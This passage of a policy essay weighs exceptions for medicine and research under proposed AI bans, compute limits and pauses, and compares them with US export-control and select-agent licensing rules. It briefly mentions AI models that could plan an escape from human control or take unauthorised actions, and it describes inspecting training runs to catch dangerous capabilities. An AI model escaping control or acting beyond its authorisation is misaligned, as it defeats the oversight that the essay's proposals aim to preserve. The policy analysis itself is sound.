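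The Sanders–Casar bill, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 1e25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

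*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, lists no exception for medicine or safety research, and press accounts of the bill's text mention none. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar hopes for "medical breakthroughs" and says the bill would not pause all AI. The threshold would then protect medicine, since anyone could train a smaller model for any purpose.

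The threshold may not protect every biology model. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, including the ability to help design biological weapons. A model that predicts how a virus might escape a vaccine could have that ability at well under 1e25 FLOP. If this ban applies to small models too, it could affect medical research more than the pause would. Exempting medical research from the ban would also be hazardous, because it would allow the ability that lawmakers meant to prohibit. Vetting users, as Anthropic does for biologists, would handle that risk better than letting medical companies build and keep such models without conditions.

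Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A cautious medical company might therefore give up lawful projects that are close to what the bill prohibits, so a written exception could help even where the bill already permits the work. The sponsors may have a chance to add one. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and if it does not pass before that Congress's term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

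Safety researchers would have a more limited role. The new department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would require studying those capabilities first. But the sponsors' summary contains no exception that would let a safety laboratory train a new advanced model during the pause, even to study how such models fail.

### Two biology models measured against the limits

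ESM3 and Evo 2 are among the largest narrow models in biology. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on proteins, and researchers can use it to propose new proteins with a chosen structure or function. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners trained Evo 2 on DNA from all the main branches of life. Evo 2 can predict which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are likely to be harmful.

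EvolutionaryScale put the training compute of its largest ESM3 model at 1.07e24 FLOP. Evo 2's can be estimated with the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, where a token is one letter of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, which gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2e24 FLOP. The table lists other models for comparison.

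| Model | Trained for | Computation (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft | Against a limit of 1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | Under 1e22 | Free | Below |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | About 1e23 | Monitored | Below |
| GPT-3 | General language | About 3e23 | Monitored | Below |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | 1.07e24 | Banned | Below |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | About 2.2e24 | Banned | Below |
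| GPT-4 | General language | Over 1e25 | Banned | Above |

Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train another ESM3 or Evo 2 at full size without an exception, even though neither model can hold a conversation. Yet a developer could train another GPT-3, a general language model that can hold one, if inspectors did not object. This is because the draft limits training computation, which is a poor guide to how broad a model's abilities are.

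A medical exception therefore makes sense for models like these. They could still help someone misuse biology, but they cannot write software or plan an escape from human control, the main danger the halt is meant to address.

The exception would bring only a modest benefit at first, though. ESM3 exceeded the limit by 7%, so its developers could have complied by training it for slightly less time. Evo 2 would have to be trained with a little under half the computation it used, and a version trained with about a twentieth already exists. AlphaFold 2, whose leading developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, would need no permission at all. The benefit of an exception is the difference between the best model a laboratory could lawfully train and the larger one it wants. That difference may grow if biologists find that bigger models work much better, or if the treaty's technical staff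 lower the limits, as the draft allows.

If the limit were 1e25 FLOP, neither model would need an exception. Raising it for everyone would save medical researchers from having to apply, but it would also let anyone train general models with ten times as much compute. MIRI wants strict limits partly because better algorithms and chips keep making dangerous models easier to train. A treaty could instead keep the 1e24 limit for general models and set a higher one for models trained only on biological sequences, molecular structures or medical scans. Developers would know in advance what they may do, and the council could keep its votes for harder cases.

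### When "for medicine" means a general model

Many medical researchers also want a model that can read thousands of papers, write code to analyse a trial, plan an experiment and operate specialised tools. Only general models have these abilities. To build a better one, a developer would train it on huge amounts of text and code, and add medical material or extra medical training.

The result would still be a general model, whatever purpose the developer gave in its application. Programming ability that helps with genomes also helps with hacking and AI research, and anyone who stole the model could use it for either. A narrow model avoids most of this danger but may lack the abilities that made researchers want an exception.

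One reply is to limit the training data, for example to protein sequences. Inspectors can check this fairly easily, because protein sequences look nothing like a copy of the web. A model trained only on them will stay narrow, but it won't be able to read medical papers. A developer could add ordinary text and remove material on hacking and AI research, but this weakens the protection a lot. In the modular training experiments by Roland and colleagues, the network kept considerable ability in fields that the researchers had switched off. A developer also can't delete reasoning from a dataset, because it isn't a separate topic.

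Excluding dangerous data from a model's training offers little protection if others can add it later. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, to make misuse harder. But they also published the trained model, so anyone with those genomes and enough chips can train it further on them. A developer granted an exception to a halt should therefore keep its model in a monitored facility and let outside researchers use it remotely.

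Inspection during training offers more protection, because inspectors can test the model's abilities instead of relying on the developer's stated purpose. For example, they could set limits in advance on the model's scores on tests of programming, AI research and deception, and stop the run if a checkpoint exceeds them. Under *Article IX* of the MIRI draft, the agency could also place auditors inside projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. A raw checkpoint may perform much worse than the finished model, so inspectors would have to give it extra training and tools before testing it.

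The agency's inspectors would also need rare skills. A note to the same article quotes David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Inspecting a model is easier than building one, but even if good inspectors are a few times more common than such developers, the agency could closely supervise only a small number of excepted projects.

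Inspectors have less control after training. At two bytes per parameter, the largest ESM3 model takes up about 196 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of three H100 chips, so a thief could run it on far fewer than the 16 chips at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Training methods can spread too. Evo 2 uses a new network design that handles long sequences faster than a transformer, the usual design for language models. If a similar advance in a medical project also let developers train general models with less computing power, publishing it could undermine the halt.

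The third reply is to use existing general models for medicine and train new models only if they are narrow. A general model can read papers, write code and use a specialised model to design a protein. This approach fits the proposal by Scher and colleagues, who want their agreement to preserve access to current, safe AI applications. The MIRI draft would also allow developers to adapt an existing model with up to 1e23 FLOP of further training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is enough to train on about 167 billion tokens, which would cover a great deal of medical text.

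This is the best of the three replies in the first years of a halt, because medicine loses only what new general models would have added to existing ones, and that loss starts small and grows. Negotiators could therefore begin without an exception for new general models and reconsider at the conference that would take place every three years under MIRI's agreement. By then, they would know more about how much medicine was losing and how well inspection worked.

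But some existing models may not count as safe. MIRI wrote its agreement before Anthropic announced Mythos, and a model that can do expert-level biology may also help someone with forbidden AI research. Medical users might keep access only through providers that monitor what they ask.

### A speed limit on AI research

The speed limit in Amodei's November essay would restrict one use of a new model but not medical uses. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. If the model was otherwise available, a hospital could use it to look for new drugs during that time without needing an exception.

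Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The commitment covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Safety and security staff can still use a new model during that time, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This exception is sensible because they need to examine the model before others rely on it.

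The boundary between safety and capabilities research is harder to enforce than the one between medicine and AI research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and related work. These employees may do valuable safety research, but they also know how to use the results to make a model more capable. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and these evaluators could check what staff do with a new model during the 14 days.

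Critics think the wait is much too short. Häggström, a mathematician, calculates that 14 days for each of six model generations would gain only 84 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Medical researchers might also get better models a few months later. An exception could not prevent that delay, because the models would not exist yet.

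The same essay disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Existing models, including Mythos 5.2, remain available. The passage, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, does not mention vetted users. A pause on "general release" would allow Anthropic to give vetted users a new model first, as it did with Mythos Preview in April, but the passage does not show that it has done so or plans to.

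An exemption for vetted users would fit the stated reason for the pause, since Anthropic already switches off some misuse classifiers for them. It would fit less well with another delay described in the same passage, in which Anthropic limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. A hospital or power company is a poor place for early use of a model that might take unauthorised actions, even if Anthropic has vetted the staff carefully.

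## Export-control exceptions for open research and security tools

The AI exceptions described so far are either a few months old or still proposals, so it is too early to know how well they will last. Export-control exceptions have a longer record. Since the 1980s, American officials have let scientists and security companies share some sensitive technology with foreigners without asking permission each time.

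An exporter of dual-use goods, software or know-how must make several checks. Suppose a US company wants to sell a German bank a program that has no encryption features and launches test attacks on the bank's own network. The company first looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. The entry lists national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. The company then checks a country chart, which shows that exports to Germany controlled for those reasons need a licence.

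The company can still avoid applying for a licence if it qualifies for a licence exception. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added the entry for these programs to the list. The entry allows ACE, an exception for cybersecurity exports, but rules out another that eases trade with close allies. If the country, buyer and intended use meet ACE's conditions, the company can deliver the program without sending BIS any paperwork. Other exceptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *License Exceptions* (2019) cover temporary exports, replacement parts, gift parcels and humanitarian donations.

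Some material is not subject to these checks because the regulations do not cover it. The main example is published information, and the research exclusion also places results that scientists have yet to publish outside the regulations.

### Research that scientists intend to publish

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied the problem. It found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

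President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (September 1985), relied on that finding. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded work, the agency funding it had to classify it, and had to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. The agency also had to review its grants periodically so it could classify work already under way. Unclassified work was otherwise to be free of restrictions.

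The directive did allow other restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcomed the policy but warned that it contained a loophole. Scientists therefore also needed protection in the export rules themselves, and section 734.8 now provides it. Under that section, set out in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, BIS does not control the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them.

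Intent to publish is a sensible test because there is little point in guarding results that will soon appear in a journal. If a professor needed a licence to discuss an experiment with a foreign student, the student could still read about it a year later. The test is also unattractive to a secret weapons programme or a company with a valuable process, since relying on it means giving up secrecy. A university can usually apply the test by reading the research contract.

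But the test does not depend on how dangerous the results are, so a harmful discovery is exempt from export control if the researchers plan to publish it. The 1985 directive left such cases to classification, and it covered only federally funded research.

Researchers lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons, or decide not to share their results. They keep it if a sponsor only checks a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. They also keep it if every journal rejects their work, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, because they still intended to publish. The exclusion covers only what comes out of the research. If a company gives a laboratory controlled technology, BIS still controls that technology, even if the laboratory will publish everything it learns.

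The prosecution of J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, showed how a contract can remove this protection from academic work. His case fell under the separate rules for military technology, which have a similar research exclusion. Stony Brook University explains that this exclusion does not cover government-funded research if the funder has imposed specific controls on who may see the results.

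From 2004, Roth consulted on an Air Force project to control the flight of small drones with plasma devices. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011) recounts that he signed a subcontract acknowledging export controls on the second phase, and that the contract barred foreign nationals from the project. He still let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access project data or equipment. The university's export control officer told him the data were controlled and he could not take any abroad. In May 2006 he went to China to lecture, carrying one project report on paper and others in electronic form. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but he had a student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

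Roth told the export control officer that the subject of the research was in the public domain. A jury convicted him in 2008 on 17 counts, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. On appeal, he argued that the work was not yet military because the next tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The judges replied that the controls applied to every stage of a project whose final goal was a military drone.

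Roth had published in this field for years, so he could probably have discussed much of the underlying science with the same students. He lost that freedom for the drone data because of the Air Force's funding terms. The case was fairly easy, though. Roth had signed the terms and received several warnings, and the jury had to find that he knew he was breaking the law. The case gives little guidance on a researcher who honestly misreads a contract, and one conviction cannot show how often people abuse the exclusion.

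Nobody has to register to use the exclusion, so there seem to be no figures for how much research it frees from licensing or how much of that research has helped a foreign military. The Corson panel's finding is the best evidence that the leakage was small, but it is more than 40 years old. In 1985, the White House already thought the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with industry.

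### How a rule against spyware caught security researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 it added "intrusion software" to the lists. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) describes the targets of the controls as internet monitoring centres and the spyware that governments use to watch individuals. Supporters hoped to keep such products from governments that would use them against dissidents.

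The Wassenaar Arrangement's member states controlled the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself. Their definition of intrusion software, quoted in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items” Put Security ...* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014), covers software designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections and then do something such as extract data. Negotiators told Just Security that they wanted to curb commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers use.

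Their wording, however, described a technique that defenders also use. A penetration tester's program delivers code that gets past a computer's protections. Researchers who explain to a software company how an exploit works are passing on know-how for developing intrusion software. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, argues that defining software by its technical abilities, regardless of its use, sounds objective but fails. AI companies have had the same problem with filters that judge a biology question by its wording.

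The US draft rule made matters worse. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It expressly covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities (the ability to exploit flaws still unknown to the software's maker), and could have demanded source code from applicants. It expected to soften the effect by granting broad licences to some users, but admitted it did not know what the rule's impact would be.

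Google (2015) expected to need thousands of licences under the rule, perhaps tens of thousands. Its engineers discussed flaws across many countries by email, in bug trackers, by instant message and in person, and Google thought the rule could cover all of these discussions. BIS had said that the rule would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes, but Google doubted that the text supported this. Waiting for licences would also have hurt users, because attackers could exploit a flaw before the engineer who found it had permission to tell a colleague.

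BIS received almost 300 comments. Many objected that the definitions were too broad, that licensing would burden legitimate work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. BIS concluded that it could not fix the problem by amending its own draft, and the United States went back to the other member states to renegotiate.

In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement published changes that narrowed the export controls on equipment and software to "command and control" systems, excluded products that only deliver ordinary updates, and exempted know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who had worked to improve the text, welcomed the result, according to Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

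The exemption covers information sent to the people responsible for fixing a flaw, or for coordinating the fix, so that they can fix it. An American who finds a flaw in a German company's router can therefore send the company an exploit and explain how it works. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) list bug bounty organisers, system administrators and incident response teams among the possible recipients. The exemption does not cover sending the same explanation to a researcher who has no part in the repair, so the sender needs another basis, such as an intention to publish.

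Some researchers wanted a wider exemption, because they share exploits to learn how to prevent future attacks as well as to fix known flaws. BIS declined to change the definition, replying that much of what they described, such as discussing attackers' tactics or naming a vulnerable product, was already outside the controls. That may be true, but a researcher has to understand several pages of definitions to be sure. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), who studied the dispute in its historical context, found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously.

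The dispute also delayed American controls on spyware, which took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. BIS already controlled many of the products because they contained encryption, which made the gap smaller. Still, the original restriction had no exception for defenders, and a narrower one might have protected dissidents sooner.

### ACE, the exception for cybersecurity exports

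The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the American rule in 2021, adding the 2017 exemptions to the control list and creating a license exception, ACE, for the tools themselves. The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sorts buyers by country and type. Country groups D:1 and D:5 include China and Russia.

| Recipient | Most countries | Groups D:1 and D:5 | Embargoed countries |
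|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, insurers, civil health institutions and subsidiaries of US companies | Allowed | Allowed for intrusion tools, but not generally for network surveillance systems | Not allowed |
| Other private users | Allowed | Allowed only for disclosing flaws or responding to incidents | Not allowed |
| Governments and people acting for them | Allowed | Not allowed, with narrow exceptions | Not allowed |

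A buyer not covered by ACE may still get the tool if BIS grants a licence. Some other countries' governments, including those of Israel and Taiwan, also need one. In a few of these places, exporters can, without a licence, send police and courts evidence of an attack on a favoured user and send the tools to national incident response teams.

ACE is less strict about foreign staff inside the United States. A security company can share a tool with a Chinese engineer in its California office unless that engineer is acting for the Chinese government. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models made no such distinction.

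Nobody can use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation. This condition distinguishes penetration testing from illegal intrusion better than any technical definition does, but it is hard to enforce because it depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export. A buyer who plans to misuse the tool will not say so, and the exporter usually cannot see how it is used after delivery.

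BIS gives banks, insurers and hospitals special treatment by category, without vetting each one. They have a lot to protect, and a successful attack would hurt their customers. But working in a Chinese bank's security department does not prove that someone is a defender. The definition of a government user also excludes organisations in these categories, so a state-owned bank can apparently receive tools that its own government cannot.

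Exporters must also find out whether a foreign collaborator works for a government. One company warned that this would discourage work with independent researchers and bug hunters. BIS kept the requirement because a government could otherwise get the tools through a contractor. The Federal Register (2022) records both positions and a more detailed definition of "government end user", which covers bodies such as state research institutes and utilities in which a government holds 25% or more. Exporters can check some of these facts in a company register, but nobody publishes a list of freelance researchers and their government clients.

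BIS estimated that ACE would cover about 1,010 shipments a year in the newly listed categories, while 50 would need licence applications. By that estimate, the exception would remove the licence requirement for about 95% of those shipments. BIS had no direct data on these categories, so it extrapolated from total exports of telecom and computing services. Including another 120 applications for items already on the list, it estimated that the extra paperwork would take 84 hours and cost $2,520 a year.

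That sum covers only the time spent filling in forms, not the work of the lawyers and engineers who must decide whether a product is on the list and whether its buyer qualifies. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, but no commenter offered a better figure. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would be useful for only a narrow set of exports. BIS expected the opposite. Because companies file nothing when they use ACE, there is no simple way to find out who was right, and there seem to be no public figures on misuse.

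BIS had to correct two mistakes within months. As first written, ACE let exporters send evidence from hacked systems to anyone in certain countries, when BIS had meant only police and courts. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception* (2022) describes how the final rule narrowed this. The exception for encryption also lacked ACE's ban on exports for unauthorised hacking, so an exporter could have avoided the ban by adding encryption to an intrusion tool and using that exception instead. BIS put the same ban in both exceptions before it had reported any case of someone exploiting the gap.

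### ENC, the exception for encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records, but it also hides the messages of foreign armies. Licence exception ENC lets companies export encryption products on terms that depend on how sensitive the product is. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the main terms.

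| Product | Before export | After export |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | The company classifies the product itself | Annual list of products for many of them |
| Chips, programming libraries and forensic tools | Classification request to BIS | Half-yearly sales reports for forensic and some network analysis tools |
| Large network equipment, unpublished source code and penetration tools | Classification request to BIS, with limits on government buyers | Half-yearly sales reports |

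A company that has filed a complete classification request can usually export after 30 days unless BIS objects or pauses the waiting period to get more information. For many products and favoured countries, it can export immediately. Copies of the requests and reports go to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency. BIS can ask for more technical details at any time, and can suspend the exception for that product if the company does not answer within 14 days. No company may use ENC for exports to embargoed countries.

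BIS has made ENC easier to use. Its *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let companies export less sensitive products under ENC after registering and then report them once a year. According to its *Encryption FAQs*, BIS dropped the registration requirement in 2016 and opened ENC to "less sensitive" government users in most of the world. By then most encryption items were already eligible, as BIS had noted in its draft rule on intrusion software. Many mass-market products are no longer subject to the encryption controls once the company or BIS has classified them.

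The exception's scope has widened, but this doesn't look like a failure. BIS made the changes through published rules and kept tighter conditions on the products most useful to spies and attackers. Ordinary encryption mainly protects the people who buy it, and requiring a licence for each sale would have made little sense once every phone and web browser included it. BIS could instead have narrowed the restriction, sparing companies the paperwork for harmless products. But under ENC, officials still learn what companies are selling and can respond if a product turns out to be more sensitive than its maker thought.

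Reporting takes work, though. BIS's *Annual self-classification* requires a table in a set format, and a company with nothing new to list must send an email saying so. The half-yearly reports on sensitive products include buyers' names and addresses but leave out free, anonymous downloads. ENC does not require BIS to publish totals from the reports, and there seem to be no public figures on how often they have exposed a diversion.

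### What carries over to a hosted AI model

BIS's 2022 guidance on hacking tools is consistent with the Commerce Department's earlier opinions on cloud software. Under the guidance, a tester who runs such a tool from a US server for a foreign client is not exporting it, and the regulations do not cover services. If the guidance is right, a company that sends a weak hacking tool to a Chinese firm has to satisfy License Exception ACE, but a company that rents out access to a far stronger tool hosted in California does not. Four years after the guidance, the Commerce Department took a very different position with Anthropic.

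A government could close that gap by applying ACE's best condition, the ban on helping someone attack a system without its owner's permission, to hosted models. The ban suits hosted models better than exported software because the provider's duty could continue for as long as the customer has access. But a provider that is liable only for what it knows has a reason not to check how customers use its model, so the rule would have to specify what providers must check and how long they must keep records.

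The disclosure exemption suggests a way for AI providers to help people without giving them the model. BIS lets a researcher send details of a flaw to the government agency responsible for repairing it, even if that agency could not receive the hacking tool under ACE. An AI provider can do something similar by running the model itself and sending each finding only to the people who maintain the software. Anthropic's scans of open-source projects already work roughly this way. Maintainers then need much less vetting than a customer who can ask the model to attack any target, but they still have to keep the findings private until they fix the flaw.

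Copying the publication test into rules for the weights of powerful models would be dangerous. Under current rules, a company may need a licence to share a hacking tool privately, but anyone can post the same tool on the internet without one. The benefits of openness can justify that result for scientific papers, but the developer of a model like Mythos could avoid needing a licence by publishing the weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Classifying federally funded research would not catch the dangerous cases either, because most frontier developers work with private money.

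The distinction between what goes into research and what comes out of it is more useful. A university could get a restricted model under strict conditions and remain free to publish what it learned about the model's failures. The provider might ask to read the paper first, to remove a working exploit or a recipe for a toxin. The current research rule accepts a sponsor's review only to protect the sponsor's own confidential information or patents, so an AI version would need to add safety as a reason for review. It would also need to set a deadline, or companies could use the review to bury embarrassing results.

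ENC-style reports would also be easier for an AI provider to produce than for an encryption company, and more informative. An encryption company can name its buyers but usually knows little about what they do with the product. An AI provider could report how many applicants it accepted, how many accounts it closed for misuse and how often someone gained access with a stolen login, without naming customers or disclosing their questions. Officials could then widen an exception based on evidence that neither ACE nor the research exclusion provides.

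The 30-day review is harder to adapt. Under ENC, a company files a new request if it changes the encryption or certain other technical features, but not for most patches and upgrades. An update to an AI model can add abilities its developer did not plan, so the developer would have to test each version before deciding whether the old approval still applied. If a thief copies the weights, the provider has no more control over their use than an exporter has over software that has already reached the buyer.

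## Licensed research on dangerous pathogens and banned drugs

US law forbids people to possess several dozen dangerous germs and toxins, or drugs such as heroin and LSD, without authorisation. Scientists who want to study them must register first. These rules are stricter than export controls, which mostly apply when something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. The drug system dates from the early 1970s and the pathogen system from the 1990s, so both have a longer record than any AI company's vetting programme.

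The pathogen rules followed a failure to vet a buyer. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a microbe supplier. The company sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed it forged letterhead with his home address. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security* that staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials, still sealed, in his car's glove compartment. No law had forbidden him to buy plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

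Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to public health. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any could stay unregistered. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium and got one that was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the controls to possession.

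### How the select agent system works

A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, depending on whether the agent threatens people, farming or both. It must have a security plan and suitable containment, and it must admit inspectors. Each person who needs access must be cleared separately. They submit fingerprints, and the FBI checks for anything that bars them, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces or links to terrorism. The laboratory must also decide that the person has a legitimate need to handle the agent.

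The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2024 officials carried out 196 inspections, had 8,902 active approvals for individuals, and denied access to 18 people. So few denials could mean that unsuitable people rarely apply, perhaps because they know about the check or because employers have already turned them down. They could also mean that the check misses most of the people it should catch. An AI company that rejects very few applicants would have the same difficulty interpreting its figures.

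The system has its own exceptions. For example, a diagnostic laboratory may identify plague bacteria without registering, because a hospital can't know in advance that a patient will arrive with the disease. The laboratory must then report the finding and, normally within seven days, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. This exception is well designed because it starts with an event the hospital did not choose and has a fixed end date.

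Scientists can also ask officials to exclude a weakened strain from the rules, such as the Sterne strain of anthrax used in animal vaccines. The exclusion lapses if someone restores the strain's ability to cause severe disease. In 2009 a University of Chicago researcher died after being infected with an excluded strain of plague. The strain was weak because it could not easily gather iron from the body, but the researcher had an undiagnosed condition that causes iron overload. Officials had judged the strain by its effect on ordinary people. However, the infection did not spread, and requiring full security for every weakened strain would have burdened a lot of safe work.

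At first, the same security rules applied to every agent on the list, whether or not it would make a good weapon. After scientific advisers objected, President Obama ordered officials in 2010 to identify the most dangerous agents. They put 13 in a top tier, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories with these agents need three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, and must keep assessing whether staff are suitable. Applying such rules to the whole list would have delayed many scientists whose work posed much less risk.

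A list also leaves gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the controls on synthetic viral DNA and RNA cover whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern. Someone could therefore possess part of a listed virus's genome without registering.

### What the 2001 and 2002 laws did to research

Many scientists feared that the new laws would drive people out of the field. In 2010 Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman, of Carnegie Mellon University, tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, counting authors and tracing which organisations published together. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent. They also divided the number of papers on each organism by its research funding.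 Morse gives these results.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The laws probably caused only part of the increase. Moseman, in *Study*, repeats a news report that the figure for *Klebsiella*, the unregulated organism, stayed the same, but by Morse's numbers it also fell by a third. After allowing for that fall, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Funding for biodefence also surged after 2001, and a surge alone can reduce the number of papers per dollar because laboratories spend the money on new buildings and costly animal experiments that take years to produce results. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge, so the comparison cannot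 separate the effect of the laws from that of the money.

Some of the feared harms did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of scientists and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had taken control. The total number of papers rose, and more organisations joined the field. But new authors left at a higher rate than in the comparison field, though some may have been students who finished their degrees.

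The laws' effect on foreign collaboration was mixed. American and foreign scientists wrote more joint papers on Ebola but fewer on anthrax, and the anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The laws affected that research least, so the cause may have been caution or some other change after 2001. Interviews suggested a worse effect. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant quotes Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist who had waited nine months for a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed a US soldier in Afghanistan. When Hensley joined the Army's laboratory in 1998, clearance to enter its most secure area took about a month. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter even the less secure laboratory used for training. The Army had its own rules on top of the federal ones, so a university scientist might have waited less.

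Much of the paperwork did little for security. Researchers had to record the volume of each sample, even when they moved material between containers in the same laboratory. Vickie Sutton, a specialist in biodefence policy, pointed out that someone could take a little of a live culture and grow more, and no vial would be missing. Counting stock works for explosives because they do not reproduce. The same objection applies to the weights of an AI model, which a thief can copy.

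In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the personal check as the most effective part of the rules. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and only one confirmed loss, of a fungus. The FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. This record suggests that laboratories kept good track of their vials, but by Sutton's argument, the theft of a drop of culture would have gone unnoticed.

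### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, who worked on anthrax vaccines and had legitimate access to the bacterium. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

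Investigators had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care by comparing rare genetic variants. They also pointed to the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted. But other people had access to material from the flask, and some colleagues doubted that Ivins had the equipment and time to prepare the spores. A National Academies panel that reviewed the science in 2011 found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account but too weak to establish the source by itself. The rest of the evidence was circumstantial, and no jury heard it.

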